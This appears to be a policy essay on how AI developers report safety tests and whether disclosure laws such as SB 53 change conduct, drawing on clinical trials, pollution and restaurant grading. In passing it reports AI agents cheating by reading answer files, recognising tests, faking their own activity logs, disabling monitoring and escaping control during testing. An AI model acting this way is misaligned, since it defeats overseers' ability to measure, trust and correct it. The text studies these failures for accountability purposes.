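Several groups have proposed what a test report should include. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers, interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, and built a public tool that collects published results and shows what each one leaves out. *EvalCards*, a separate paper by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), proposes a short summary format meant to make results easier to reproduce, understand and hold someone accountable for.

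The list below combines the main points of the first two, with invented examples from a hacking test.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The ability in question | "We tested whether the model can break into a small company's network unaided." |
| Model version and safeguards | "We tested the released version with its refusals switched off." |
| Elicitation | "The model had a command line, web search, and ten attempts of up to eight hours each. Three engineers spent two weeks improving the harness." |
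| Tasks and grading | "There were 100 unpublished tasks. Two specialists checked each one and its grading." |
| Result and uncertainty | "The model solved 12 of the 100 tasks (95% interval: 7% to 20%)." |
| Comparison | "Professional testers with the same tools and time solved 55." |
| Cheating and test awareness | "It got three more tasks by reading the answer file, which we counted as failures. It mentioned being in a test in 9% of runs." |
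| Tests left out | "We ran a phishing test but don't report it, because the grading was unreliable. We did not test attacks on cloud services." |
| What would have changed the conclusion | "Before testing, we decided that 30 solved tasks would make us treat the model as dangerous." |
| Review and disagreement | "Our own staff ran the test. One of five reviewers thought the harness was too weak to support our conclusion." |

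McCaslin and colleagues warn about selective disclosure and ask for results under alternative conditions, but their 28 criteria don't include a list of the tests that a developer ran and didn't publish. Such a list is worth adding. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of looking safe on any single test. If the developer runs ten independent tests, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes the model look safe, and the developer could then publish only that result.

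Stating in advance what would change the conclusion makes it harder for a developer to choose a danger threshold that suits its results. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the model solve 12 tasks can always set it at 15, so that the model falls below it.

Developers already do some of this reporting. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares release documents from four developers. In its document for o1, OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Meta reported the risks of Muse Spark before and after it added safeguards.

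Most published results include much less detail. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The most common omission was the maximum length of the model's answers. For the 180 pairs of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders gave on average 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may miss settings that a developer described elsewhere.

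Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. In about half the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% that Reuel and colleagues allowed. Some of this variation is due to chance, since scores on a test of 100 tasks can easily vary by more than 5%. But without the settings, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from chance or from the test harness.

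### Two reports compared with the list

Many readers learn of a test result from a launch announcement and never open the system card. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a new test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48% of the time, compared with "0% of cases" for Astra.

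That claim specifies the ability, the two models and the result, and the comparison between Astra and its predecessor is useful. But it omits the number of cases. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% if there were 50 cases, but only 0.3% if there were 1,000. It's also unclear whether Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards. If it had them, part of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the model. The claim also omits how often Astra recognised the test, which is the first thing to check about a perfect score, given METR's warning about models that suddenly misbehave less. A system card could include all of this information, but the claim will reach many more people than the card.

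METR's summary of its work on Sol does much better. It names the test suite and the type of harness, gives intervals for two of its three estimates, and shows how the result changes with the scoring rule. It discloses that METR focused more on the model's abilities than on its intentions, and that OpenAI had to approve the text and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

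The summary still has gaps. METR received two versions of Sol, one without the usual restrictions, and the summary doesn't specify which one produced the time horizons. It describes the cheating rate as the highest METR had detected in a public model but gives no percentage. It also omits what time horizon would have led METR to conclude that Sol could automate AI research. Readers needed to know what evidence would have changed METR's conclusion, because METR had set its own measurements aside as unreliable.

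### Method or guarantee

Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model lacks a particular ability. Sol's score on the puzzle games nearly tripled after its release without any change to the model, and the same could happen with a dangerous skill once someone writes a better harness. If the law punished every developer whose stated limit later proved wrong, developers would state as few limits as possible.

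A guarantee is reasonable for a narrow job under fixed conditions. A company that sells a bookkeeping system could promise no more than two errors per 1,000 invoices, measure the error rate on a large sample of its customers' records, and pay compensation if the rate is higher. The company doesn't have to be certain that it will keep the promise, because it can include the cost of compensation in the price.

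For everything else, a law can fairly require developers to disclose the method and the uncertainty. Reporting these takes little work compared with running the test, since the testers already know which version they used and how many runs they made. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of their criteria. Where a detail would help an attacker, they would let the developer give it to an independent body, which would confirm in the published report that it had seen the detail. A small developer that can afford only 100 runs can say so and report that, even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

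As with safety frameworks, a developer can accurately describe poor work. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can satisfy their standard even if the tests behind it are badly flawed. For severe risks, a law should therefore also require a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories. Regulators can check that effort by looking at staff time, tools and computing budgets, even when they can't check whether the result is right.

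Developers should also have to correct a reported limit when they learn it was wrong. OpenAI set a good precedent when it publicly withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. But documents that companies published in the meantime still contain scores from the test, and a buyer who reads them today may find no warning that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

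## Whether required disclosure changes conduct

A law that makes developers disclose more is worthwhile only if somebody acts differently because of it. A developer might test more carefully, or a hospital might choose another product. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think this seldom happens. In a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

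Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that lawmakers, companies and readers all contribute to the failure. Lawmakers like disclosure rules because they seem to solve a problem at little cost. Companies have reason to comply with the letter of the rule but not to make the document useful. Readers lack the time or knowledge to use it. Someone who met 50 disclosures a week and gave each five minutes would spend more than four hours reading, and most people sensibly don't read them at all. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

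Defenders of disclosure usually reply that a few expert readers are enough. Researchers and journalists can read a system card and tell everyone else what matters in it. An insurer that covers hospitals against chatbot errors could ask for error rates and charge hospitals more for using a worse product, even if they had never opened a system card. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

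Intermediaries can only use what a disclosure contains, though. An insurer can price a measured error rate but can do little with a warning that "our model may make mistakes". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that lawmakers should decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. Disclosure may sometimes still be the answer, and studies from other fields suggest when.

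### Clinical trials

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials, which opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers who register a trial have to name in advance the main outcome they will measure, as researchers did in a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a study of 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might once have reported as the main result.

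This compares two periods, so registration may not explain the whole fall. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, and industry funding didn't explain the difference. Registration probably stopped some researchers from choosing their outcomes late.

Many researchers registered their clinical trials only when they had to. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in time, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year. A later law required many sponsors to post results within a year of finishing a trial. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials covered by the law and reported in 2020 that 41% had met the deadline. The regulator could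 fine late sponsors but had not fined any.

### Factories and water companies

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, under a law that Congress passed after the Bhopal disaster in India. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

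The 45% probably overstates what the register achieved. Congress tightened the air pollution laws in 1990, which would have reduced some emissions anyway. The factories also estimate their own releases, and Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found that government air monitors did not always record falls as large as those the companies reported.

A study of drinking water provides better evidence because it has a comparison group. From the late 1990s, larger American water suppliers had to mail every customer an annual report on water quality, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most households can't switch water suppliers,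 so the companies were probably responding to complaints and embarrassment more than to lost sales.

### Restaurants

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Supporters of disclosure cited the study for years as proof that a simple label can prevent harm.

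In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness, using more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to neighbouring southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

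Restaurants' inspection scores rose under required disclosure, but their food may not have become safer. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may be inclined to award a few extra points, and a kitchen can prepare for what inspectors check without becoming safer. Similarly, a developer could raise a published safety score without making its model safer.

### Advisers who admit a conflict

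Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make conduct worse. In their experiment, students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had seen the jar up close sent each student a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the students whose adviser earned more from a high guess learned of this conflict of interest.

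| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure raised the biased suggestions by another $4. The students discounted them too little and earned less than students who had received no disclosure. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt that a warned student was responsible for the result.

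In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, however, advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Requiring developers to disclose that they pay their own auditors might therefore lead some to choose a more independent arrangement, but those with no alternative may just feel freer to make optimistic claims.

### What separates the successes

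Disclosure worked best when companies had to report their own conduct in a fixed unit to someone who could act against them. Journals could reject a paper, investors could sell shares, and water companies had to send bad news to every household they served. Disclosure worked badly when it warned one person who had to decide alone what to do.

It also matters whether outsiders can check what is disclosed. Anyone can compare a published trial with its register entry, but few people can check a factory's estimate of its own emissions. Fewer than half of trial sponsors reported on time when the law set a deadline but the fine for missing it went unused. The AI laws can be judged on the same points, though they have had much less time to work.

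### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own units, so it has not produced figures that readers can compare between companies. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Nobody outside the state government can count the confidential reports yet, because the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. So far, only Zhu has measured change in the published documents, and that small sample of revised frameworks showed no gain in openness after the act took effect.

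The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or escaping control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

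The case shows one way SB 53 can affect conduct. Once a company publishes a rule, outsiders can compare a release with it, and the company has to defend any difference in public. This scrutiny also gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By the end of November 2026, no public finding on the complaint had come to light, nor had any fine against a developer under SB 53.

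#### An attack below the threshold

The act's incident-reporting requirement failed its first serious test, the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

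Snow's reading is debatable. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as reportable deception because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. The state would still have had to decide that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable officials could disagree about that, and a company that wants to avoid reporting will read that requirement narrowly.

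The outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed to look only at June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Examining the earlier period and the response would have shown whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. An official with the power to compel answers would not have had to accept these limits.

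SB 53 could still succeed by giving lawmakers evidence for later rules, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope, but so far much of the evidence has come from other sources. Nine days after signing two acts on AI auditors, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to suggest stronger laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies. California acted that September after a summer of incidents that companies had disclosed voluntarily or that victims and reporters had made public.

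### Summaries of training data

The first summaries under California's AB 2013 are short and general. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* reports that Google posted one brief statement for generative AI services ranging from advertising to YouTube. Google admits more directly than OpenAI that its data may include copyrighted material and consumer information.

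These summaries may be all the law requires. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* notes that officials had issued no guidance on how much detail is needed. As of the end of November, no action by the Attorney General over an inadequate summary was publicly known, and xAI's appeal against the act was still pending.

Orr thinks even a complete list of the websites a company used would leave the most important decisions hidden. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know how those programs select pages. Earlier research suggests the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. A company could list every website it used without explaining why it passed over others. But the list would still help a publisher that wanted to negotiate a licence.

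Europe's template requires more, and at first the largest companies did not use it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found five summaries in March 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four passed their assessment, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

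Small teams had completed the paperwork, so the burden can't explain why wealthy companies hadn't. The later deadline for older models didn't apply to newer ones, but the companies knew they couldn't be fined until August 2026. The pattern resembles that of the clinical trials, where a duty without a likely penalty led to partial compliance and those with the least to hide complied first.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

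Regulators have obtained more by questioning developers than by waiting for them to report. After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition from 15 states that sought information from OpenAI. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) criticised the company for testing an agent without its usual safeguards and failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry, alongside general monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law.

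California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, most of the other incidents probably did too.

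The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers conduct that breaks other statutes, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53. But California brought its most important AI case so far without needing a disclosure act, and much of that case depends on statements OpenAI made voluntarily.

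California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet.

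Other companies may draw opposite lessons from the lawsuit. California cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could disable monitoring, which gives companies a reason to publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, so companies have a reason to keep better records and hand them over. The second lesson will prevail only if withholding information hurts a company more than disclosing it.

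The US Federal Trade Commission is conducting a wider investigation, which an official confirmed on September 30. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, and aims to uncover the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. The commission can act against deceptive claims about any product, so it could act against a false claim about ordinary accuracy that SB 53 does not cover. It had announced no findings by the end of November.

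In Europe, no fine against a general-purpose model provider had been made public by the end of November. The Commission has been able to enforce its binding requests for information since August. These requests may already have changed what companies tell officials, but the answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell.

### A handful of firms

It will be hard to find out whether the AI laws work, because they cover so few companies. Suppose a law applies to five developers and has no effect, so that each is equally likely to get better or worse. There would still be a 1 in 32 chance that all five improved, and almost a 1 in 5 chance that at least four did. Bennear and Olmstead, by contrast, had hundreds of water suppliers to compare. Developers also react to the same events. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments since July, but it did so after a public break-in and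 while investigators were asking questions, so the change can't be attributed to SB 53.

The small number of frontier AI companies also helps. A small team of researchers can read every frontier system card, but nobody could read the disclosures of thousands of mortgage lenders. A reporter who finds that OpenAI broke a promise will have a large audience. The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider about expert intermediaries is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for most consumer products, provided the documents contain claims that can be checked.

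The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That speed is a good reason not to write this year's safeguards into a statute. But disclosure worked for factories partly because they reported the same chemicals every year. If a developer releases several models a year and reports different tests for each, readers can't see whether it is improving.

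Some figures would stay meaningful across models. California learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control by asking, and every developer could report such a count each quarter under a common definition. Developers would also need to report the number of test runs, since a company with 80 incidents in two million runs has a lower rate (40 per million) than one with ten incidents in 100,000 runs (100 per million). Auditors would have to check how well each company looks for incidents, because otherwise the one with the weakest monitoring would appear safest.

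Clinical trials offer the closest model for safety tests. A developer could register each important test before running it, along with the result that would make it delay a release. This would suit a small industry, because even five companies run many tests, and outsiders could compare each report with its registry entry. Most medical researchers registered their trials only after journals began rejecting unregistered ones. AI developers don't depend on journals in that way, but they depend on large customers. A government department or hospital chain could refuse to buy a model whose safety tests had not been registered in advance.
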